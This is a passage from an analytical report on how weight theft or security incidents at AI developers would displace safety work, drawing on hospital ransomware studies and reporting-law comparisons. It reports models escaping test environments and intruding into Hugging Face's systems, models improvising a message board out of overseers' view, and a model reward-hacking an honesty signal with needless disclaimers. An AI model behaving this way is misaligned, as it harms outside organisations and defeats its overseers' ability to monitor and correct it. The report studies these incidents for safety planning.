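The loss would probably be greater if the company suspected an insider. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of how the American government might handle AI emergencies, describes a scenario in which a foreign power steals weights from a developer, probably with an employee's help. Investigators would want to question everyone who had access to the weights, which could include safety researchers. Managers might also suspend access for the whole group until they found the person responsible.

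For a different emergency, in which AI development is running out of control, the study recommends that within 48 hours the government halt work on the dangerous model, secure its weights and convene experts. If a government reacted to a theft in the same way, senior safety staff would spend the first two days in meetings just when the company needed them to start testing.

### Judging what the stolen model can do

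A thief who runs the model elsewhere can leave out the developer's filters and train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly says that when anyone can download a model's weights, its safeguards are easier to remove and the developer can't recall the weights.

How much testing a theft would require depends on which model the thief took. If the company had released the model or was about to, staff would already have tested it for dangerous abilities, possibly with some safeguards removed. They might need only a few days to review the results and fill gaps. A model stolen during training might have no complete assessment. Staff would then have to produce one quickly and estimate how much more capable the thief could make the model with further training or better tools.

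The specialists would also have to revisit their estimate as people learned to get more out of such models. The stolen copy would matter less once equally capable models were freely available. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones, so staff might have some follow-up work for most of a year after a theft.

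Progress in training methods gives another rough guide. The computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months for language models between 2012 and 2023, according to Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study by the American research organisation RAND. If that pace continued, the computing power needed to match the stolen model would fall over six months to:

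0.5^(6 ÷ 8) ≈ 0.59, or 59 per cent of the original amount

Six months after a theft, building a model as capable as the stolen one would be cheaper but still expensive for most groups. It is therefore reasonable to assume that a few people would spend six months on follow-up, though this may be an underestimate.

Testing a stolen model is also core safety work. Staff could reuse some of the tests on the company's next model, as Anthropic did with tests it built after its July review. The company would lose only the work the testers put aside, minus any work the new tests saved later.

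### Governments and releases

Lawyers would work out which authorities the company had to notify and by when. Officials would then want to know how dangerous the model was, and security staff couldn't answer that. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal for reporting dangerous abilities to governments, also suggests that developers lend experts to help design countermeasures and help governments use the model to find critical vulnerabilities.

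Helping a government prepare banks and power companies for attacks could become the most open-ended demand on safety staff, because the government could use as much expert time as the developer was willing to give. Safety staff would have less to do if government testers already knew the model. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, had tested Mythos before news of the unauthorised access came out.

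Executives would also have to decide whether to release the stolen model or others like it. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* suggests restricting a dangerous model, or pausing its development or release, until countermeasures are ready. Holding the model back would keep it from other people who might misuse it, though not from the thief.

Some defenders might need the model sooner because of the theft. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to eight large companies and about 40 other organisations so that they could test and secure their own systems. If someone stole a model with similar abilities, its developer might want to expand such a programme quickly. Safety staff would then have to help decide who got access and monitor its use, in addition to testing the stolen model.

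A theft could also make executives more eager to release new models, because a competitor might now have the stolen one. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, has written that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", according to AsiaOne. DePue was describing the industry in general, and a theft might change some leaders' minds. But if executives hurried releases while many testers were busy, the new models could get less testing.

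### Rebuilding access rules

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) set out five levels of protection for weights, matched to increasingly capable attackers. The 2026 study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extends these levels to the techniques behind the models. The study's central principle is compartmentalisation, which limits each person to the information and systems they need.

The first two levels of protection for techniques add little to the daily workload. The third adds formal rules for classifying data and a programme to detect insider threats, which an ordinary company could probably manage. The top two levels could require isolated buildings, government-standard vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication.

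Protecting weights should disrupt work less than protecting techniques, because weights can sit on a few central servers, while techniques are also in people's heads, documents and conversations. After a theft of weights, a company could tighten access to those servers, and staff who never use the weights directly might hardly notice. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that weights can reveal some of the techniques used to make them. A worried company might also restrict access to far more than the thief had reached.

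Anthropic has been testing how much stricter rules would reduce productivity. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototype environments in which staff ran ordinary workloads to measure the loss, and it planned to start running some models in isolated environments soon. It has not published the measurements.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes stricter protection only for internal models that pose more risk than the company's best public model. This would spare most employees, but much of the burden would fall on the safety researchers who study the most dangerous models. After data breaches at hospitals, new security measures may have slowed heart attack care. If new rules at an AI developer stayed in place for years, even small delays could add up to more lost time than the emergency caused.

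### An example in person-weeks

All the staffing figures in this example are assumptions. A developer has 100 safety staff when someone steals its weights. The response takes 30 per cent of them for the first 2 weeks, 10 per cent for the next 10 weeks and 5 per cent for another 26 weeks:

(30 × 2) + (10 × 10) + (5 × 26) = 60 + 100 + 130 = 290 person-weeks

Over the whole 38 weeks, the 100 staff would normally work 3,800 person-weeks, so the loss is:

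290 ÷ 3,800 ≈ 7.6 per cent

The last phase takes more than twice as much staff time as the first, although it involves only five people. An outsider who looked only at the first fortnight would miss nearly four fifths of the lost time.

Now suppose the company moves 30 engineers from product work into safety work for 12 weeks. That is a fifth of the number Anthropic moved off product work in April 2026. They contribute 360 person-weeks, so to make up the loss they need to be this productive compared with the safety staff:

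290 ÷ 360 ≈ 81 per cent

Experienced engineers might manage that when building monitoring software or secure test environments, but probably not when judging whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. If they were only half as productive, they would make up 180 person-weeks, and the company would still be 110 person-weeks short, or 2.9 per cent of the total. To close that gap, they would have to stay for about 19 weeks instead of 12.

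Newcomers also need help from the people they are meant to relieve. If each engineer took up one week of a safety specialist's time, the loss would rise to 320 person-weeks, and the engineers would have to be 89 per cent as productive as the specialists to make it up in 12 weeks. If each took up three weeks, the loss would be 380 person-weeks, and the engineers couldn't make it up in that time even if they were as productive as the specialists.

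### How the result changes with the assumptions

Each row of the table changes one assumption and keeps the others the same. "Other staff" are the safety staff not working on the response.

| Assumption changed | Person-weeks lost | Share of 3,800 | Productivity the 30 engineers need |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 290 | 7.6% | 81% |
| Half as many people in every phase | 145 | 3.8% | 40% |
| Twice as many people in the first 2 weeks | 350 | 9.2% | 97% |
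| Twice as many people in the next 10 weeks | 390 | 10.3% | 108% |
| Twice as many people in the last 26 weeks | 420 | 11.1% | 117% |
| New controls slow other staff by 3% throughout | 395 | 10.4% | 110% |
| Other staff work at half speed for the first 6 weeks | 540 | 14.2% | 150% |

Where the required productivity is above 100 per cent, the company would need more engineers or would have to keep them longer. The largest loss comes from the last row, which represents a precautionary pause. In the first two weeks, 70 people are not working on the response, and in the next four weeks, 90 are not:

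0.5 × [(70 × 2) + (90 × 4)] = 250 person-weeks

That is nearly as much as the response itself takes. Six weeks is plausible, since OpenAI was still restarting some of its research six weeks after the Hugging Face incident. The half-speed figure is a guess. Extra engineers on safety teams would do little to reduce this loss if they also lacked access to the models. They could help more by getting the secured systems running again.

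The estimate might also be too high, because it counts every hour spent on the response as lost. If a third of those hours produced tests that the company would have had to build later anyway, the loss in the original example would fall to about 193 person-weeks, or 5.1 per cent. The engineers would then need to be only 54 per cent as productive.

These totals don't show which teams lose people. Suppose the five people needed for the last 26 weeks all come from a ten-person team that tests models for hacking ability. For those six months, the team would lose half its capacity, while the safety staff as a whole would lose only 5 per cent. Thirty engineers elsewhere in the company could offset the loss in the total without running any of the missing tests. The developer would be better protected if it had already trained other staff, or arranged for outside testers, to take over some of that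 team's work.

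## Where the comparison with hospitals holds and where it fails

Hospitals are a good guide to what an AI developer would lose if an attack disabled its research computers. They are a weaker guide to a theft of model weights, because the thief takes a copy and every system keeps running. After a theft, safety work would suffer mainly because staff were busy responding or the developer paused the work, and hospital researchers have hardly measured either effect. Whether losing safety work did harm would depend largely on how much the developer's other work slowed down at the same time.

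### The five causes compared

| Cause | What happened at hospitals | Would it happen after a theft of weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Lost tools | Patient numbers fell by about a fifth and deaths in hospital rose | No, unless the developer locked its models |
| Response work | Few clinicians moved, but a shortage of specialists slowed repairs | Yes, and probably for a larger share of safety staff |
| New controls | Heart attack care slowed in a national study and sped up in Florida | Possibly, but even the direction is uncertain |
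| Precautionary pauses | Researchers couldn't separate them from the damage | Probably, judging by the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Money and attention | Spending on advertising and IT rose, with no visible cut to clinical payrolls | Unclear |

The ransomware studies provide the strongest evidence of displacement, but they measured what happens when staff lose their tools, and a theft leaves the tools in place. Their results would apply to an attack that caused an outage at a developer, though the size of the effect could be very different, because a nurse can write a prescription by hand but testing a model requires a computer. Some safety work, such as testing, would stop completely, while other work, such as writing up results, would continue.

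OpenAI had a small outage of this kind shortly before the Hugging Face intrusion. On July 4, its models' activity overloaded Artifactory, an internal service that supplied software to the test environments. Staff rebuilt the service and had restarted the hacking tests by July 8, according to OpenAI. Losing this one service interrupted core safety work for up to four days.

After the quick restart, the models regained internet access on the day the service returned, and three days later they were inside Hugging Face's systems. Getting a hospital's scanners working early helps its patients, but a developer that restarts a risky test before it understands what went wrong may cause a second, worse incident.

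The comparison holds better for response work, since an AI developer could also depend on a few specialists, as the Irish health service did. But security and safety staff at an AI developer share far more skills than a hospital's network engineers and doctors do. The Irish finding that few clinicians joined the response therefore probably understates how many safety staff an AI developer would need for its own.

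Keeping safety staff out of an incident response can also make the response worse. OpenAI's security team responded to the July outage by removing exposed credentials and having Artifactory rebuilt. The rebuild happened to erase a message board that the models had improvised to share information. The leaders of the response did not realise what the board was, although another team had seen a model using it in late May. Someone who studied model behaviour might have recognised the danger, so involving them for a few days could have been worthwhile.

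Even in hospitals, it is unclear how much harm results when specialists are absent. Deaths rose during nurses' strikes, but Neprash and colleagues also cite a study of heart patients admitted while senior cardiologists were away at national conferences. Those patients were less likely to get intensive treatment, yet their death rate was no different. A developer that lends a few senior researchers to an investigation for a week may likewise see little harm, but sending a whole testing team may do more, as the strikes did.

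New controls are the hardest cause to compare. A delay of 2.7 minutes may matter to a heart attack patient, but it would make no difference to a six-week alignment study. But rules that require a review before each experiment could matter a great deal, and they may affect safety staff more than others because safety staff work with the most dangerous models and tests. OpenAI applies its strictest security requirements to all work related to hacking, which would include tests of how well weaker models can hack.

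The AI cases are better evidence about precautionary pauses than the hospital data, because OpenAI and Anthropic both said which tests and training they had stopped.

The hospital findings on money and attention apply poorly to AI developers, because a hospital with thin profit margins faces different limits from a developer with large investors. Attention may be scarcer than money at a developer. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board oversaw the company's review of the July incident, but OpenAI hasn't said whether the committee put off other business.

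OpenAI also had fewer experienced safety leaders. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) lists four recent departures, including those of Johannes Heidecke, who was head of safety systems, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. The timing alone doesn't show that the incident contributed to the departures.

### Patients can't wait, but some research can

A hospital can't stop people from falling ill while it repairs its computers. An AI developer creates much of the risk that its safety staff manage, so it can reduce that risk by stopping its own work. If it stops training a model, the safety tests for that model can also wait.

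An AI developer may be able to catch up on delayed research later, whereas a patient with a blocked artery can die within hours. The contrast is weaker for other patients. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, a review of case studies and social media posts, lists people with chronic pain, cancer and orthopaedic conditions among the groups at risk. Many of them could wait a few days without lasting harm, but not several months.

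Earlier research had found that American hospitals often give treatment that doesn't improve health, so Neprash and colleagues did not assume that ransomware would harm patients. Some of AI developers' safety tests are probably redundant too. Skipping a test does harm only if it would have revealed a problem that nothing else caught in time.

Some safety work is urgent, however, especially during training. In February 2026, staff at Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model was also adding excessive disclaimers to gain a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training and restarted from a version that had not learned these habits. If the people watching the training had been busy with a security incident, the company might have had to discard weeks of training or might have missed the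 problem.

Postponed work still takes time to do. In the ransomware data, patient numbers returned to normal within three weeks but don't appear to have risen above normal afterwards, so the hospitals probably didn't make up the lost visits. A safety team that returns to its usual pace after an incident stays behind unless it gets extra people, works longer hours or drops other work.

### Why the relative pace matters

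Suppose a developer normally does 100 units of safety work and 100 units of capability work (work that makes its models more powerful) in a quarter. An incident cuts safety work to 80 units and capability work to 85. The ratio between them falls from 1 to:

80 ÷ 85 ≈ 0.94

If safety work falls to 90 units and capability work to 70, the ratio rises instead:

90 ÷ 70 ≈ 1.29

The developer loses safety work in both cases, but in the second its models also gain capabilities more slowly, so safety staff have more time to work before the risk grows.

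These figures are invented but realistic in size. Stopping all capability work for two weeks of a 13-week quarter would cut it by 2 ÷ 13, or about 15 per cent, leaving 85 units. Forlini reports that OpenAI's two-week halt covered only part of its research, so its total capability work may have fallen by less, although OpenAI held back its largest training run for longer.

To turn the ratio into dates, suppose that a new model needs 200 units of capability work, that its safeguards need 200 units of safety work, and that both kinds of work return to 100 units a quarter after the incident. Each lost unit then delays the work it was meant for by a hundredth of a quarter, or 0.13 weeks.

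| | Safeguards ready | Model ready | Safeguards compared with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No incident | Week 26.0 | Week 26.0 | On time |
| Safety work 80, capability work 85 | Week 28.6 | Week 28.0 | About 5 days late |
| Safety work 90, capability work 70 | Week 27.3 | Week 29.9 | About 18 days early |

The developer could avoid the harm in the first incident by delaying the release for five days, and in the second it wouldn't need to delay the finished model at all. The harm therefore depends on whether the developer releases the model when the safeguards are ready or on a fixed date.

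#### Rivals and fixed release dates

The main objection is that rivals don't stop when one developer does. If a rival finishes an equally dangerous model in week 26, the first developer's slower pace doesn't delay that model. Any safety research the rival was going to borrow from the first developer would arrive 18 days late in the first incident and 9 days late in the second.

Anthropic has cited concern about rivals to argue against pausing alone. It had committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to control them, but it withdrew that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Its explanation began with the case of a single developer pausing to put safety measures in place.

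A fixed release date causes the same problem inside one company. If the developer in the example released its model in week 26 regardless, staff would have completed 180 of the 200 units of safety work after the first incident and 190 after the second. The ratio would no longer matter, because slower capability work would not give safety staff extra time.

The reply is that much safety work protects against the dangers of one particular model. A rival's progress doesn't make OpenAI's Astra more dangerous, and OpenAI can delay Astra until its own tests are complete. OpenAI did delay it, and a White House official told Axios that the company had voluntarily informed the administration. Axios also reports that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that pacing means developers giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, however long that takes.

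Rivals may also slow down. Anthropic paused some training and tests within weeks of OpenAI doing so, although Axios points out that neither company stopped development altogether. Anthropic says it can decide alone to pace its own work, but pacing the whole industry requires governments and companies to coordinate. It wants industry-wide pacing to be lawful and verifiable, and no such system constrained its rivals in the summer of 2026.

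The relative-pace argument is therefore convincing for tests and safeguards that must be finished before a release. It is weaker for general alignment research, because other companies' models may need the results sooner. It is weakest after a theft of weights, because the thief already has the capability and the original developer can't slow them down by training its next model more slowly. If safety staff are helping banks or power companies prepare for attacks with the stolen model, a delay to the developer's next model doesn't make up for any of the time they lose.

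The ratio also doesn't measure how far behind safety work was before the incident. A developer whose safeguards were already months late could improve its ratio to 1.29 for one quarter and still release a dangerous model. No developer publishes a measure of safety or capability work that would let outsiders calculate the ratio.

### Effects on neighbours and rivals

When ransomware closes an emergency department, patients arrive at nearby hospitals within hours, whether or not those hospitals are ready. Dameff and colleagues found that during the San Diego attack, hospitals across the county turned ambulances away for a combined 47 hours on a typical day, up from 27 hours before. The overload therefore spread beyond the two neighbouring hospitals they studied in detail.

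Neighbouring hospitals also limit the damage by doing work that the attacked hospital can't. Neprash and colleagues found no measurable rise in deaths among patients already at these hospitals, even at those in the attacked hospital's local service area. For those hospitals, the estimate was 1.8 extra deaths per 1,000 patients, with an interval from about −3 to 6.

An incident at one AI developer affects others through information. OpenAI's disclosure in July led Anthropic to review and stop its own tests of hacking ability, so OpenAI's incident displaced core safety work at a company whose systems nobody had attacked. Hospital researchers would count this as a spillover, but it differs from a crowded waiting room because Anthropic chose to act and found serious problems of its own.

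The information can also save work at other developers. Details OpenAI had published gave Anthropic a realistic test that it would otherwise have had to invent. Anthropic deliberately trained a model in 80 environments where models could cheat, then put it through simulations based partly on those details. The model tended to break out of its simulated test environment and attack other systems. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree.

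Neighbouring hospitals can take patients from a hospital hit by a cyberattack, but a rival AI developer can't easily take over safety work displaced by a security incident. The rival would need access to an unreleased model to test it, and the developer would be especially reluctant to give that access after a theft. Independent testers, the nearest substitute, could reduce the loss if they already had secure access to the model, but they might have to serve several worried developers at once.

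### How good the AI evidence is

Neprash and colleagues studied 74 ransomware attacks, whereas the AI evidence comes mostly from two companies in one summer. Meta also disclosed in August that a model under development had hacked an outside system after a testing company misconfigured its environment, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026), a news report on the representative's website. The three developers' cases are too similar to count as independent tests of what would happen after a theft.

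In all three cases, the company's own models gained access to other organisations' systems. None involved the theft of model weights, and no model copied itself out of Anthropic's control in the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July. This probably biases the evidence towards finding that safety work expands, because a theft would give alignment researchers much less to investigate.

The way these incidents became public is another source of bias, because each had a victim outside the company. Hugging Face announced the intrusion before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible, so OpenAI could hardly have kept it secret. A theft of weights might go unnoticed by anyone outside the company. The public incidents may therefore be the ones companies respond to most visibly, pausing more work and moving more staff than they would for a theft they kept quiet.

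Nearly all the information on staff and paused work comes from the companies. Anthropic did not release its logs even when Casar asked for them. Reports of pauses are easier to believe than claims about added safety staff because they are less flattering, though a company can also use a pause to show that it takes safety seriously.

AI developers also have no outcome measure equivalent to patient mortality. Researchers could count how many planned assessments staff finished before a release, but this would measure displaced work, not harm. A company could keep the count steady by shortening each assessment.

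A comparison group would be almost as hard to find. The ransomware researchers could compare attacked hospitals with distant ones, but frontier AI developers all follow one another's disclosures. If researchers had compared OpenAI with Anthropic before and after OpenAI's disclosure, they would have seen safety tests stop at both and might have concluded that the incident had little effect.

The hospital studies measure effects much better than the AI cases do, but they concern a different kind of work. Although the AI cases are about safety work itself, they show only that security incidents could displace it, with no estimate of how often this happens or how much harm it does.

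### What companies must report after an incident

Researchers could study hospital breaches because American law makes hospitals report them. California and the European Union (EU) now require AI developers to report some incidents too. The table compares the rules.

| | American hospitals | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a theft count? | Yes, if it exposes patients' health information | Only if it results in death or injury | The Act defines incidents by harm; a voluntary code adds theft of weights |
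| Deadline | 60 days for breaches affecting 500 or more people | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at immediate risk | Without undue delay; 5 days for theft under the code |
| Who can see the reports? | Anyone, for breaches affecting 500 or more people | Officials; the public gets a yearly anonymised summary | EU and, where appropriate, national officials |
| Must they say which staff moved? | No | No | No |

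SB 53, a California law signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most powerful AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025). Unauthorised access to model weights, or their theft, counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury", so a developer could have the weights of its best model stolen and have nothing to report under this rule until someone was hurt.

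The 24-hour deadline doesn't close this gap. It applies when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but on a literal reading a theft isn't a critical safety incident until it has injured someone. Other laws might still require the company to tell the authorities.

The law also covers mass harm, loss of control that injures someone, and some cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls. The deception must materially increase the risk of a catastrophe and happen outside a test designed to provoke it. The July intrusion at Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would probably have to qualify under the deception rule. Lawyers could argue over whether it did, because the models were taking a hacking test at the time.

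A report need only include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the emergency office's page on the law, invites developers and members of the public to report confidentially. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From January 2027, the office must publish a yearly summary, but only of anonymised and combined information.

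The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and possible ways to correct them, to the European Commission's AI Office. The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, also covers serious cybersecurity breaches in which someone copies a model's weights. The code is voluntary, but EU officials are more likely to learn about a theft under it than California officials are under SB 53.

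These rules would not directly show whether an incident took staff away from other work, and neither do the hospital reports. The hospital reports were useful because they named the hospital and the date, so researchers could compare its patients' outcomes before and after the breach. An anonymised yearly summary of AI incidents would not allow this comparison, even if developers published detailed records of their safety work.

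Other parts of SB 53 might indirectly reveal a loss to safety work. Before releasing a new frontier model, a large developer must publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside testers took part. Outsiders could compare these reports for models released before and after a known incident. Less thorough assessments or fewer outside testers would be a warning sign, though not proof that staff had moved away from safety work.

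Large developers must also send the emergency office summaries of the risks from using their models internally, by default every three months, so officials could notice a problem if a summary is late. But a developer can set another reasonable schedule, and the public doesn't see the summaries.

Employees may be the most likely source of direct evidence. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents who report a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, according to the National Law Review. A tester whose team had lost half its people for six months might know which assessments were late. The delay alone might not meet the law's standard of danger, but the tester could report it if it broke a commitment in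 the company's published safety framework, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their frameworks.
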